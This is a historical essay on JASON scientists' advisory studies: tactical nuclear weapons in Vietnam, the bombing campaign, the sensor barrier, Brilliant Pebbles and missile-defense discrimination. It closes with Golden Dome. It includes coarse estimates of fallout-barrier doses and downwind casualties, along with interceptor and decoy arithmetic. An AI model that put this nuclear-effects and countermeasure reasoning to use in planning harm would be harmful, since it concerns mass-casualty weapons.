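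Deitchman doubts that the Jasons would have volunteered to study this subject unless officials had been discussing it seriously. He had often heard military planners say that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass, where the road ran along a steep hillside that bombers kept missing. Finkbeiner wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Deitchman also told her he remembered John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, asking for the issue to be looked at. Peter Hayes, who ran the Nautilus Institute, a research group on nuclear policy, suggested to Deitchman that the scientists' wish to write the report had met a need in McNamara's office, and Deitchman agreed. This is probably the best answer the evidence allows, though Deitchman warns that his memory may have distorted events after nearly forty years. For instance, he writes that he took no part in the nuclear study, but the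 report thanks him for "very substantial help".

### Strikes on an army in the forest

Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, considered only strikes on military targets inside the war zone, with as few civilian deaths as practicable. They left out attacks on the cities of North Vietnam and China because they wanted to address technical questions and avoid moral and political ones. They spent a total of three man-months on the work and called almost all their conclusions tentative.

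The JASON scientists began with existing war games. In games at the Research Analysis Corporation, an Army contractor, each nuclear strike on troops fighting a large conventional battle caused about 100 enemy casualties on average. North Vietnamese soldiers and the Viet Cong, the southern guerrillas, moved in small groups under trees, which made them hard to find. In one Army exercise, the crew of an observation plane flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company and a tank company and spotted none of them.

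War games at the RAND Corporation had made nuclear weapons look far deadlier. In one, 34 weapons killed 33,000 men, and in another, 208 weapons killed 140,000. Dyson and his three colleagues thought such figures were probably ten times too high, because RAND's players had marched 310,000 men through the passes within a few days and had not let them react sensibly to nuclear attack. The games also covered only days or weeks of a war that would last years. They expected that if the games ran for two or five years, the enemy would retire into the forest and the fighting would end in stalemate.

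Some targets did suit nuclear weapons, such as airfields, bridges and missile sites. A large explosion could also block a trail by flattening the forest across it. But "a tree can only be blown down once", and the fallen trunks would shelter people from the next blast. To estimate how long a trail would stay blocked, the four guessed that one man could clear ten feet a day. At that rate 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day, so they could reopen much of the network within a month or two of a strike with several hundred 100-kiloton weapons. The four had no detailed basis for choosing ten feet, but one foot seemed too little to them and a hundred too much.

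They worked out more fully whether radioactive fallout could form a barrier. Suppose explosions spread the products of Y megatons of fission evenly along a front L miles wide, and that T days later a man walks across at V miles an hour. His dose, in the unit called the rem, is roughly

60,000 × Y ÷ (L × V × T^1.2).

The depth of the barrier does not affect the dose, because the same fallout spread over a deeper strip is thinner. The formula includes a power of T because the radioactivity decays. For a two-week-old barrier and a man walking at three miles an hour, the dose is about 800 × Y ÷ L. Dyson and colleagues judged that a soldier could take 40 rem twice without noticeable effects, so a barrier had to deliver at least 40 rem. This requires one megaton for every 20 miles of front every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year for a 100-mile front.

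The wind would then carry fallout beyond the barrier. People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem every two weeks. If the wind blew their way half the time, they would receive about 400 rem in a year, enough to kill many of them. Any fallout barrier strong enough to stop a man on foot would therefore threaten the lives of everyone who stayed within 200 miles on either side. The calculation favors the barrier by assuming flat ground and an even spread, so the real case would have been worse.

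Bombing the supply lines with nuclear weapons would also have been wasteful. RAND had estimated that one such weapon was as effective as about twelve conventional sorties, so a nuclear campaign equivalent to Rolling Thunder would have used about 3,000 weapons a year, and porters and bicycles would still have gotten through.

### Fourteen bases

American forces in South Vietnam lived on 14 main bases, which contained about 70 target areas, each about two miles across and packed with men, aircraft or supplies. Guerrillas already reached the edges of almost all of them on foot. If the Soviet Union supplied nuclear shells for mortars or recoilless rifles, porters could carry 50 to 100 of them down the trail in several months, and submarines could land a few much sooner. Dyson and colleagues estimated that about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, fired together, would essentially destroy the American ability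 to fight in Vietnam. An explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons at each of three bases would kill perhaps 5,000 Americans, about as many as were dying in the war each year.

They also considered defenses. Splitting a base like Da Nang into ten parts of the same total area would triple the perimeter that troops had to guard. Blast shelters were affordable, at about a tenth of what the bases had cost, but building them would show the enemy that the Americans expected nuclear war.

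This argument depends on a Soviet decision that nobody could predict. China had far too few weapons for a crippling attack, and the lightest Soviet warheads the four knew of weighed about 1,000 pounds, too heavy for guerrillas to handle easily. They listed reasons for Moscow to respond, including its rivalry with China, but conceded that fear of a general war might deter it from replying with nuclear weapons. Dyson said in 1998 that the United States would have lost in a couple of weeks. The four had been more careful in 1967, when they expected heavy attacks on the bases to become possible within three to six months of an American first strike, if the Soviets chose to help.

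Despite their rule about politics, they added a short section on political consequences. They thought that even the least provocative nuclear strike could lead to general war, that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations, and that the example would encourage insurgents elsewhere to seek nuclear weapons. They wrote that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

### Conclusions expected from the start

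After the Pentagon declassified the report, the Nautilus Institute published a commentary in which Weinberg described how he came to the work. He had been appalled by the idea of using nuclear weapons, and his first reaction already included the report's main points, that the weapons would not help much and that using them would expose American bases to attack. The group left ethics out because discussing it would cast doubt on their impartiality, and because their readers would think themselves equally good judges of right and wrong. Weinberg says the analysis was honest but that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". If he had expected different conclusions, he would not have helped write the report, for the ethical reasons it omits.

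Wellerstein answers that neutrality and objectivity are different. This defense works for the calculations. A reader who distrusts Weinberg can check the fallout formula or replace ten feet a day with twenty, and most such changes don't alter the conclusions. Some assumptions also favor nuclear weapons, such as the idealized fallout barrier, while others count against them, such as the emphasis on Soviet supply.

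Still, the Pentagon was receiving filtered evidence. If Weinberg had thought the weapons would work, the Pentagon would have had a report without him or no report at all, and would not have known why. This matters less for a published paper, because someone with the opposite motive can write a reply. A secret report may never get one, and this report gave its readers no sign of its authors' feelings. They would have served McNamara better by stating their moral objection in a paragraph and then doing the same calculations, though a hostile general would have found that report easier to dismiss.

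### Whether the report had any effect

Deitchman makes the strongest claim for the report's influence. He had heard frequent talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam before the study and heard none after he returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966. He infers that McNamara stopped the talk or refused to consider the idea, and concludes that the study "had the desired effect". Levi, in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, also writes that policymakers shelved the option after the report, but acknowledges that nobody knows how seriously they had considered it.

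Little in the documentary record supports this. Hayes reminded Deitchman that on 1 February 1968 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the Pacific commander to have planners examine nuclear options for relieving Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base. Richard Steadman, another of Hayes's sources, remembered informal talk of nuclear strikes on the dikes north of Hanoi. Deitchman had already limited his claim to what he had personally heard. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research until about then, did not recall any briefing on the report. Hal Lewis, who chaired JASON, told Hayes that the nuclear study had been no big deal.

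Deitchman attended the meeting with McNamara around the start of September 1966 and cannot remember whether nuclear weapons came up. McNamara said he had read the report and did not need a briefing, opened it at pages he had marked, and talked mostly about the barrier. The final version of the nuclear study is dated March 1967 and cites a magazine article from 19 August 1966, when the summer session was over or nearly over. If McNamara had seen any of the study by the time of the meeting, it was probably a draft or a summary.

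Even if McNamara read the whole report, it may have changed little, because the four wrote that military experts and the general public already widely agreed with their conclusion. They had replaced an intuition with an analysis, which could have been valuable in an argument with someone like Taylor, but no such argument appears in the evidence. Dyson remembered no official reaction: "It disappeared from sight and we went on to other things." Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect.

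The report's title was public but its contents were secret, so colleagues in France and Italy saw Dyson's name beside the words "nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia" and assumed the worst. Weinberg could not explain what he had written until the Pentagon released most of the text in December 2002.

### The bombing study

The Jasons who examined Rolling Thunder concluded that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy. Its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, it had plenty of labor for repairs, and its forces in the South needed only a small flow of supplies. Deitchman contributed a short paper on the ground war, arguing that the U.S. strategy of killing enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them could not work, because the other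 side started most of the fighting and could keep its losses in line with its recruitment.

JASON's study of the bombing was an independent challenge because it drew an unwelcome finding from secret data and went to the man in charge. McNaughton complained that the figures on casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether he had a winning strategy, and Deitchman understood him to mean that the study had failed because it had not proved that he had one. McNamara was more receptive. In October 1966 he advised Johnson to stop increasing the bombing of the North and to build a barrier, but Johnson allowed the bombing to grow in 1967. JASON studied the subject again that year, and the Pentagon's secret history of the war gives the new study its own section in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*. Congress could use such material openly only after that history leaked in 1971, as the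 staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did in *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972).

### The sensor barrier

Dyson told Web of Stories that JASON did not design the barrier. He said the work belonged to "JASON East", a separate and more senior group in Massachusetts that dealt with McNamara and shared only JASON's name and administration. Deitchman, who took part in the design while Dyson was working on something else, contradicts much of this. He remembers devising the basic scheme with five Jasons, including Fredrik Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall, during an afternoon at a girls' school in Massachusetts. He then spent most of the main summer session, in California, working on the scheme and helping to write the report. Senior scientists from the Boston area, including Kistiakowsky and the MIT physicist Jerrold Zacharias, gave the project much of its influence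 with McNamara, which may be what Dyson had in mind.

The designers wanted to find traffic that pilots could not see. Aircraft would scatter small mines over the trails and drop sensors among them. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-detecting buoys, would hang in the trees and pick up engines or the sound of someone stepping on a tiny noise-making mine. Seismic sensors would stick in the ground and detect vibrations. Both kinds would radio their signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which would relay them to a control center. Analysts there could compare when successive sensors responded, work out a convoy's speed and direction, and send bombers to where it should be a few minutes later. The designers estimated that the barrier would cost about $800 million a year. McNamara went ahead with it after they told him it had about one chance in twenty of succeeding.

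The Pentagon divided the project in two. Marines began building a line of strongpoints and cleared ground just south of the border between the two Vietnams, but never finished it. The press called it the McNamara Line. The Air Force operated the airborne system, later named Igloo White, over Laos for about five years from the end of 1967. Its control center was in Thailand.

The sensors had their clearest success at Khe Sanh, where their designers had not planned to use them. When North Vietnamese troops surrounded the base in early 1968, the Pentagon sent sensors meant for the trails to the area around it. According to Deitchman, the Marine officer who directed the base's artillery had visited the Jasons in Santa Barbara and knew exactly how to use the sensors to locate enemy troops. Deitchman calls them very instrumental in ending the siege. He had a stake in the system and carried McNamara's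 messages about it to the American commander in Vietnam, but his claim is plausible because the attackers had gathered around a fixed point within range of heavy guns. He thinks that conventional firepower on this scale made nuclear weapons unnecessary there. If so, the barrier may have done as much to keep nuclear weapons out of the war as the report by Dyson and his colleagues.

The system found many trucks on the trail, and bombers destroyed some of them, though nobody knows how many. The Air Force claimed tens of thousands destroyed or damaged, but American intelligence officers discounted its figures heavily. In the spring of 1972, after more than four years of Igloo White, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. The system probably made each ton harder to deliver, but the bombing study had already explained that this would not be enough, because a force that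 needs few supplies can keep fighting even after losing most of what it sends.

### Protests and resignations

The Pentagon Papers also revealed JASON's part in the barrier, and members became targets of harassment. Dyson recalled that Sidney Drell was violently and physically harassed, especially at Columbia University, and said that Murray Gell-Mann suffered as well. In 1972 the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz and a local group of radical scientists published a booklet on JASON, *Science Against the People*, which Parallel Narratives reprints. They complained that famous professors kept up their academic reputations while quietly helping the Defense Department, and that these professors were "not free to answer" when asked what they did.

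Secrecy made the critics' case hard to refute. Weinberg, for instance, could not tell a protester that his contribution had been a report against nuclear weapons. But the critics had a stronger argument than their guesses about particular reports, which was that Zweig and Kendall had helped design a system for killing people in secret, so their universities and students could not argue with them. Bridger (2011) argues in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that physicists after Hiroshima had mostly asked what each of them should feel guilty about, but by the late 1960s the quarrel was over institutions, so belonging to JASON became an offense in itself.

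Several members left. Of those, Dyson spoke most with the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, who objected less to the barrier than to any association with a government that was doing such bad things. His interviewer named Francis Low and Weinberg as others who resigned, and Dyson agreed. Dyson stayed. His work for the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in the Second World War had convinced him that the worse the government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. He also thought that resigning would look like a confession.

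Kistiakowsky's case is harder for those who stayed. According to Bridger, he opposed the war and hoped the barrier would calm it and end it sooner. Military leaders instead used the work to promote what he had hoped to prevent, and he quietly resigned from government service. His mistake was to treat the barrier as a substitute for bombing when he could not make the military use it that way. When Johnson stopped bombing the North in November 1968, the Air Force sent more of its aircraft to Laos, where the sensors helped choose their targets.

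In the summer of 1966, the JASON study group told McNamara that his bombing had failed and offered him a sensor system to replace it, which shows that scientists who design a weapon can still judge the war it serves. Having an alternative probably made the bad news easier for him to accept. But it also gave him something to do other than reconsider the war, and it left the Jasons poorly placed to say later that their own system was failing too. When advisers have designed a system, people who had no part in the design need to assess it once it is running, with access to the raw sensor records. The one-in-twenty estimate suggests that the designers knew the odds. But McNamara, who had asked for their help, was free to ignore those odds, and the people who would have disputed his choice in public did not know he had made it.

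## JASON on missile defense

The Pentagon requested one of JASON's two best-documented studies of missile defense, and Congress ordered the other. In 1989 the Pentagon office in charge of missile defense asked the Jasons to review Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors into orbit. The office's chief scientist was already sure that the plan was sound and wanted a prestigious group to agree with him. The study ordered by Congress, carried out in 2010, examined whether American defenses could tell a warhead from a decoy. The Missile Defense Agency paid for that study and received much criticism. In both studies the Jasons judged other people's designs, unlike in some of their work on the Vietnam War.

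### Warheads and decoys

A long-range missile burns its rocket motors in the boost phase, coasts through space in midcourse, and drops its warheads back into the atmosphere in the terminal phase. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, a modern solid-fuel missile's boost phase lasts less than three minutes, its midcourse phase 30 to 45 minutes, and its terminal phase about 30 seconds. Defenders have the most time in midcourse, where the main American defense against long-range missiles operates. A rocket carries a small "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by the force of the collision.

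Decoys are hard to tell from warheads in midcourse, when both are coasting through space, because there is no air to separate them. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, so a balloon released beside a one-ton warhead will travel along the same path for half an hour. In the atmosphere, drag would slow the balloon almost at once. In space, the defender has to look for other signs, such as an object's temperature, wobble, or radar reflection. The attacker can disguise these by heating a decoy, spinning it, or hiding the real warhead inside a balloon of its own. Missile defense specialists call the task of picking out the warhead "discrimination." They face it even when the attacker isn't trying to fool them, because spent booster stages and fuel tanks travel along with the warhead.

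A defense that cannot tell warheads from decoys needs many more interceptors to provide the same protection. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy missile releases one warhead and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. Three interceptors fired at the warhead will all miss 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so the defender stops it about 97 percent of the time. If the missile also releases nine decoys that look exactly like the warhead, the defender has to fire three interceptors at each of the ten objects, or 30 in all, to keep the same odds. A defender with only three interceptors, each fired at a different object, will stop the warhead just 21 percent of the time (3/10 × 0.7).

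The defender can save interceptors by firing one at each object, checking what is left, and firing again. With three rounds, this takes about 14 interceptors on average (10, then about 3, then about 1). But the same tactic would take only about 1.4 against a lone warhead, so the nine decoys still increase the number of interceptors needed tenfold.

Imperfect discrimination reduces the number of interceptors needed but also lowers the chance of stopping the warhead. Suppose the sensors correctly dismiss eight of the nine decoys but mistake the real warhead for a decoy one time in ten. The defender now usually fires six interceptors instead of 30. However, the chance of stopping the warhead falls to 0.9 × 0.973, or about 88 percent, and firing more interceptors can never raise it above 90 percent. The example also overstates the defender's chances because it treats misses as independent. If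 a design fault makes one interceptor miss, the next two will probably miss as well. For comparison, by the end of 2017 the United States had installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California.

In this example, each extra decoy requires three more interceptors, and a decoy is much cheaper than an interceptor. JASON wrote in *MDA Discrimination* (2010) that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill can in principle field countermeasures that the defense cannot handle "at any reasonable marginal cost". It added that an attacker could do without decoys by using warheads that maneuver or, as the technically simplest countermeasure, by launching more missiles at once than the defense can handle. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles became harder to hit by accident, because they tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere and scatter debris around the warhead.

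### Brilliant Pebbles

One way to avoid the problem is to destroy the missile while its motor is still burning, before it has released anything. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, included interceptors in orbit for this purpose. The first design put them in large satellites, nicknamed garages, but a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a garage and every interceptor in it. Costs were also rising quickly.

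Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed scattering the interceptors singly. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom 2004), by the historian of the Pentagon's missile defense organization, describes the idea as it stood in 1988. Each interceptor, or pebble, would carry its own sensors and computer, find a rising missile without help from the ground, and ram it. Wood thought that technology only a little ahead of camcorders and scientific workstations would be enough, that a pebble could weigh as little as 1.5 kilograms, and that mass production could cut its price to $100,000. He considered about 7,000 a reasonable number, and he estimated that even 100,000, for the worst attack he could imagine, would cost only $10 billion.

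The plan needed many pebbles because satellites in low orbits keep moving, and at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the earth. Pentagon researchers had pointed this out as early as 1960. But a pebble in the right place could destroy ten warheads and all their decoys with one collision. Charles Infosino, who had led an earlier study of the plan, told Baucom that Wood had limited the pebbles to the early part of a missile's flight to avoid having to tell warheads from decoys in midcourse.

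Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization until the end of January 1989, left a memorandum urging the Pentagon to push ahead. He thought the system could be working in five years for less than $25 billion. His successor, Lieutenant General George Monahan, wanted reviews first. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported his announcement that the Defense Science Board (the Pentagon's own committee of technical advisers) and the Jasons would study the concept over the summer. By then, estimates of the price of a pebble ranged from $250,000 to $1 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Not So 'Brilliant'* criticized the early claims about cost and effectiveness as too optimistic and said the plan's advocates were now looking for new justifications.

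### The review of 1989

In June and July 1989, the Jasons studied whether the pebbles' components and the system for controlling a battle would work, and how other interceptor designs compared. On 23 August the physicist John Cornwall, who led the study, briefed Monahan and other senior people in missile defense. According to Baucom's notes, Cornwall praised the use of many independent interceptors and said that the Jasons had found no technological "show-stoppers" or fatal flaws. He also said that industry could probably build a pebble with current technology and a better one with technology a couple of years away. The written report, JSR-89-900, is dated September 1989 on its cover and 3 October on its documentation page.

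Baucom quotes parts of the report's executive summary, in which the Jasons wrote that research on such interceptors "deserves continuing support" and that there "does not appear to be any obvious technological show-stopper". In the same sentence they listed problems that the program had to address: doubts about the performance of readily available technology, commercial electronics that were not hardened against nuclear explosions, and "serious countermeasures threats". An enemy could set off nuclear explosions in space near the pebbles. The Jasons named six types of countermeasure that deserved more study, and the government classified four of them.

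They didn't claim to know how serious a threat the countermeasures posed. "Anyone can invent countermeasures," they wrote, but most need detailed study and engineering to show which ones work, and some would cost the attacker too much. They recommended a full contest between teams playing the attacker and the defender, with the best people available on both sides.

The Jasons were encouraging about letting pebbles choose their own targets. Two pebbles will sometimes chase the same missile while another missile gets away, so the defender needs more pebbles than it would with a central controller. The Jasons thought the extra pebbles would probably cost less than the controller. The design would also avoid relying on a few large, valuable satellites that are hard to defend.

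### Whether the Jasons thought the plan unsound

*Science* magazine reported in June 2019 that JASON had judged Brilliant Pebbles technologically unsound. But in the passages Baucom quotes, JASON recommended that research continue and explained why one of the scheme's central design choices made sense. Reviewers do not usually do that for a scheme they think is unsound, so on the public evidence the *Science* account is wrong about the report's main conclusion.

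Baucom, who worked for the Missile Defense Agency, comes closer, but his summary also overstates the finding. It merges the briefing, where Cornwall spoke of no show-stoppers, with the report, where the Jasons wrote that none was obvious. An executive who hears "no fatal flaws" may well conclude that the system will work, but the Jasons' wording allows that a countermeasure nobody has yet thought through could prove fatal. They also endorsed research, not deployment.

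Some doubt remains because Baucom quotes only from the first volume, an executive summary. The report isn't on the Federation of American Scientists' public list of JASON studies, and the discussion of the four classified countermeasures is presumably the part most likely to contain harsher language. *Science* may have been relying on somebody's memory of that part, or of individual Jasons' general views on missile defense. But if the classified pages had concluded that the plan was unsound, the summary would have misled its readers badly.

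Baucom's footnotes may be more revealing than the passages he quotes. In March 2001 he exchanged emails with O'Dean Judd, who had been chief scientist of the missile defense organization and had played a key part in setting up the JASON review. Judd had analyzed the concept himself and was certain that it was sound. He thought that if a body as prestigious as JASON reached the same result, this would provide important validation. Some of his colleagues opposed the idea because they expected the Jasons to be biased against the program. (Baucom also lists a Dean Judd, almost certainly the same man, among the government members of the 1988 study that first endorsed the pebbles.)

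Judd also explained that, since the Jasons had found no major flaws, he thought it important for them to say so as strongly as possible, or opponents would use their criticisms to attack the program. "No show-stoppers" was supposed to be a categorical endorsement that the press could not misconstrue. Baucom's summary of the emails doesn't make clear whether Judd suggested the phrase or only approved it. The Jasons' written sentence was less categorical. It includes the words "appear" and "obvious" and leads straight into the list of problems. This could be ordinary academic caution or a small act of resistance. We can't tell which from Judd's account, because he was recalling events from twelve years earlier and had wanted the endorsement.

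None of this shows that the sponsor captured the Jasons, who seem to have reached an honest technical judgment. Judd's colleagues worried that the Jasons would be hostile, and he wanted their approval because people would not expect them to give it easily. But their review was not an independent challenge, since the sponsor had asked a question it believed it could already answer and got roughly the answer it wanted.

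### An endorsement and its uses

The Jasons' study was one of several that Monahan had planned to feed into a decision by the Defense Acquisition Board, the Pentagon committee that approves large weapons programs. The Defense Science Board's task force met six times between June and September, along with the Jasons and other review groups, and likewise reported problems but no fundamental flaws. In support, it noted that several "competent and independent" groups had already examined the design. A countermeasures exercise found that the pebbles faced only the threats that every other weapon in space faced. A cost review estimated that the whole first-stage defense would cost $55 billion with pebbles and $69 billion with garages.

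The reviews broadly agreed, but they were not very independent of each other. The groups met, heard many of the same briefings, and cited one another. The administration had also partly made its decision already. In June 1989, while the Jasons were still at work, President Bush signed a directive that put "particular emphasis" on concepts such as Brilliant Pebbles. The Acquisition Board never held the December meeting at which it was to weigh the evidence, and a Pentagon official authorized Monahan to take the next steps without it. In March 1990 Henry Cooper, a former arms negotiator whom the defense secretary had asked for an independent review, wrote that nobody had identified any "technological roadblocks".

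Cooper also recommended that the Pentagon consider using pebbles against warheads in midcourse, a task he acknowledged was very difficult and one that Wood had designed them to avoid. Livermore then came up with Genius Sand, in which each pebble would carry about a dozen interceptors weighing less than a kilogram, so that it could attack both decoys and warheads. The Jasons had found no obvious show-stopper in a system designed for an easier task.

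Less favorable judgments came from people the missile defense organization had not asked. A Livermore analysis, *ASATs vs Brilliant Pebbles*, considered whether pebbles could survive anti-satellite weapons by maneuvering or by using decoys or defensive rockets, and found that none of these was clearly economical. Livermore had invented the pebbles, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. In March 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Strategic Defense Initiative* at the request of Senator Sam Nunn. According to its subtitle, estimates of the pebbles' effectiveness "Are Based on Many Unproven Assumptions".

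The pebbles had also failed their first flight test, in August 1990. An explosive bolt fired too early, and controllers lost contact 81 seconds after launch. The fault was in the rocket, not the pebble's equipment, so the test provided little evidence about the concept. In January 1993, with Congress holding back money, the Pentagon reduced the program to a technology demonstration. Department of Defense auditors put spending from October 1989 to November 1993 at nearly $1.1 billion.

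Cooper went on using the Jasons' finding for decades. In *Update 1989-90 Brilliant Pebbles Studies!* (2019), written for High Frontier, the advocacy group he led, he argued that the studies of thirty years earlier had shown that space-based interceptors were feasible and affordable. He repeated all three problems the Jasons had listed, but told officials not to give significant weight to "more recent less competent and informed reviews" and to give overwhelming weight to the views of Michael Griffin, his former deputy, who was then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Unlike officials around 1970, who had claimed the support of scientists opposed to missile defense, Cooper was citing a finding the Jasons really had made, but it concerned components that were new in 1989 and a Soviet threat that had since disappeared.

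An old endorsement is difficult to withdraw. The Jasons gave their opinion to the sponsor, and no procedure required them to say later that the mission, the design and the enemy had changed. A reviewer could reduce this problem by stating in the report when the finding stops applying. In 1989, for example, the Jasons could easily have limited their conclusion to interception before the missile releases its warheads.

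### The study that Congress ordered

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2010, Congress required JASON to study how well American missile defenses could discriminate, both with the equipment they had and with the equipment they were due to receive. The sponsor had no choice about the subject or the reviewers. The Missile Defense Agency, as Monahan's old organization was now called, supported the study and, by the Jasons' account, gave them full access to the information they needed. The Jasons finished a classified report in the summer of 2010, along with an eight-page unclassified summary dated 3 August.

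The Jasons examined the interceptors in Alaska and California that protect the United States itself, and the Aegis system, which the Navy operates from ships and the agency also planned to install on land. They left out shorter-range defenses such as Patriot because discrimination matters less there.

The agency's history, as the Jasons told it, explains much of what they found. Because missile threats were growing quickly, the government had exempted the agency from some of the Pentagon's usual rules on buying and testing weapons. As a result, the agency ran flight tests to meet calendar dates, had trouble rescheduling failed tests, and often used target missiles that malfunctioned. Testing improved after a board of senior officials intervened in 2007. The Jasons agreed that the agency now had a good record of hitting test warheads, but they wrote that it did so "under conditions that often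 do not challenge the discrimination capabilities" of the system. The successful intercepts therefore showed that the kill vehicle could hit its chosen target, but not that it would choose the right one.

Outside reviewers had contributed to that situation earlier. GAO's *Missile Defense*, a 2002 review of allegations about an early flight test, describes how the program manager, after considerable debate, cut the number of decoys in planned intercept tests because an independent panel had recommended it. The recommendation was reasonable, since engineers usually want to know that an interceptor can hit a target at all before they make the test harder. A separate team, given two months to check a contractor's discrimination software, concluded that the software was well designed, with some weaknesses, and would succeed in a future test if the target objects deployed as expected, which might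 not happen in a real attack.

The Jasons also found in 2010 that the Aegis program was technically sound for older threats, but that enemies were replacing these with more dangerous ones, such as raids by several missiles at once. They described the agency as "not agile and flexible" and said it might not keep up with opponents who were building decoys. In some areas, they said, it was spending money on the wrong problems. They also credited it with some successes, including the development of a large sea-based radar.

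### The Black Team

The most useful precedent in the 2010 summary is a red team described in a footnote. A red team attacks a system or an assumption to find its weaknesses. The agency had paid the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that once administered JASON, to organize this one from outside scientists who at first had no inside knowledge of the agency's technology. They challenged the theory behind the agency's approach to decoys. The agency later gave them the inside knowledge, and they continued as the Black Team.

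It makes sense for scientists to begin a review without access to secret data and receive it later. Without access, they are in roughly the position of a foreign weapons designer, who has to guess how the defense works and may think of tricks that insiders have stopped considering. Once they have seen the data, they can check whether those tricks would succeed, but they can't unlearn it, so an agency that clears and briefs its reviewers on the first morning never learns what they would have tried without it.

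In 2006, according to the Jasons, the Black Team's recommendations radically changed the agency's approach. The Jasons credited the agency with dropping certain long-held assumptions, accepting a more realistic view of what an enemy could do, and starting new programs at once. But the agency had already paid for expensive hardware that would be difficult to change, and it could not easily alter its contracts. The Jasons thought its new approach might still fall behind the threat. Even when an agency accepts a red team's advice, the advice can come too late if the agency has already bought the system.

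### Reviewers who stay

The Jasons' main finding was that the Missile Defense Agency had "no US peer competitor in missile defense" that could independently test and challenge its technical work, although it had set up a few small review bodies and red teams. Aircraft designers have rivals at other companies who want to find their mistakes, but nobody outside the agency had the same data, a comparable staff and a reason to look.

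The Jasons recommended that the agency build long-term alliances with government-sponsored laboratories and academic groups. The agency would give these bodies full inside knowledge and fund their work, including their own simulations, without binding them to detailed contracts like those it had with suppliers. They would review the agency's programs critically, propose alternatives, supply red teams, and take part in flight tests where justified. One body should specialize in designing decoys and other countermeasures, simulating how they would do against the real defense, and, when worthwhile, building them and flying them in an intercept test. The Jasons also wanted independent statisticians to work out how best to allocate interceptors in a raid, and closer contact between the agency's engineers and the intelligence analysts who study foreign missiles.

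Unlike a JASON summer study, which can notice that tests are too easy but ends in the fall, the proposed standing group could make the next test harder. The proposal's weak point is its funding. The agency would pay its own critics, set their "broad mission guidelines", and decide whether to cooperate when they wanted to use a test flight. Full access and a separate budget would count for a lot, but a director who tired of the criticism could let the funding lapse, and the summary describes no safeguard against this. Congress, which had ordered the study, was better placed than the agency to fund such a body.

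### What happened afterward

The government released the unclassified summary only on 3 October 2016, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Aftergood (2016) reported the release for the Federation of American Scientists in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* and wrote that it was not immediately clear whether anyone had acted on the recommendations. The full report remains classified, and the Jasons note that it contains the only evidence for a number of their findings, so readers of the summary have to take those findings on trust.

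There is no public sign that the agency created the independent countermeasures program, though it could have done some of this in secret. The long-range system failed two flight tests in 2010, in January and December, and in 2011 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not yet determined the system's full capabilities and limitations. The Defense Science Board then considered a different idea, intercepting missiles early, before they could release decoys. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group that opposes much of the program, the board ended by urging more research and testing on discrimination and said that discrimination in space was "still not a completely solved problem". After a National Research Council panel reviewed the long-range system, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the agency had yet to test it against realistic targets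 with countermeasures.

A decade later, GAO's *Missile Defense* made much the same complaint, reporting that the Missile Defense Agency had missed its testing goals for fiscal 2021. It also found that the agency's work on hypersonic weapons, a separate problem, lacked coordination with outside bodies. In 2026 the critics writing in War on the Rocks said that tests of the long-range system had never included sophisticated decoys or several warheads at once, and that the system had yet to show it could distinguish warheads from decoys. They want to cancel much of the program and can't see the classified data, but they agree with what the Jasons, who did see the data, wrote sixteen years earlier.

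### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against missiles of every kind, which he later named Golden Dome. The program's first goal is now narrower. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, a first stage due by 2028 is meant to deter a surprise attack on America's leaders or a limited strike by a country such as North Korea, and a second stage with newer technology is due in 2035. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, estimates its cost at about $185 billion. The program includes interceptors in orbit, which raises the questions about Brilliant Pebbles again. The Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to twelve firms, which are to test interceptors in space by 2028.

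Officials have kept most of the design secret. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade them even to talk about the program, according to Novelly (2026), *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a defense meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, and that its space-based layer could engage only about ten missiles at once. Guetlein replied that the budget office was "not estimating what we're building". In June Markey, Merkley, Garamendi and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome program*, pointed out that the Pentagon had refused to tell the budget office what it was building. They accepted that design details might have to stay secret but saw no reason to hide the mission or the number of interceptors. At a Senate hearing on 29 September, the budget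 office's David Mosher agreed that it had priced a notional system rather than the Pentagon's actual one (MeriTalk, *Sen King*).

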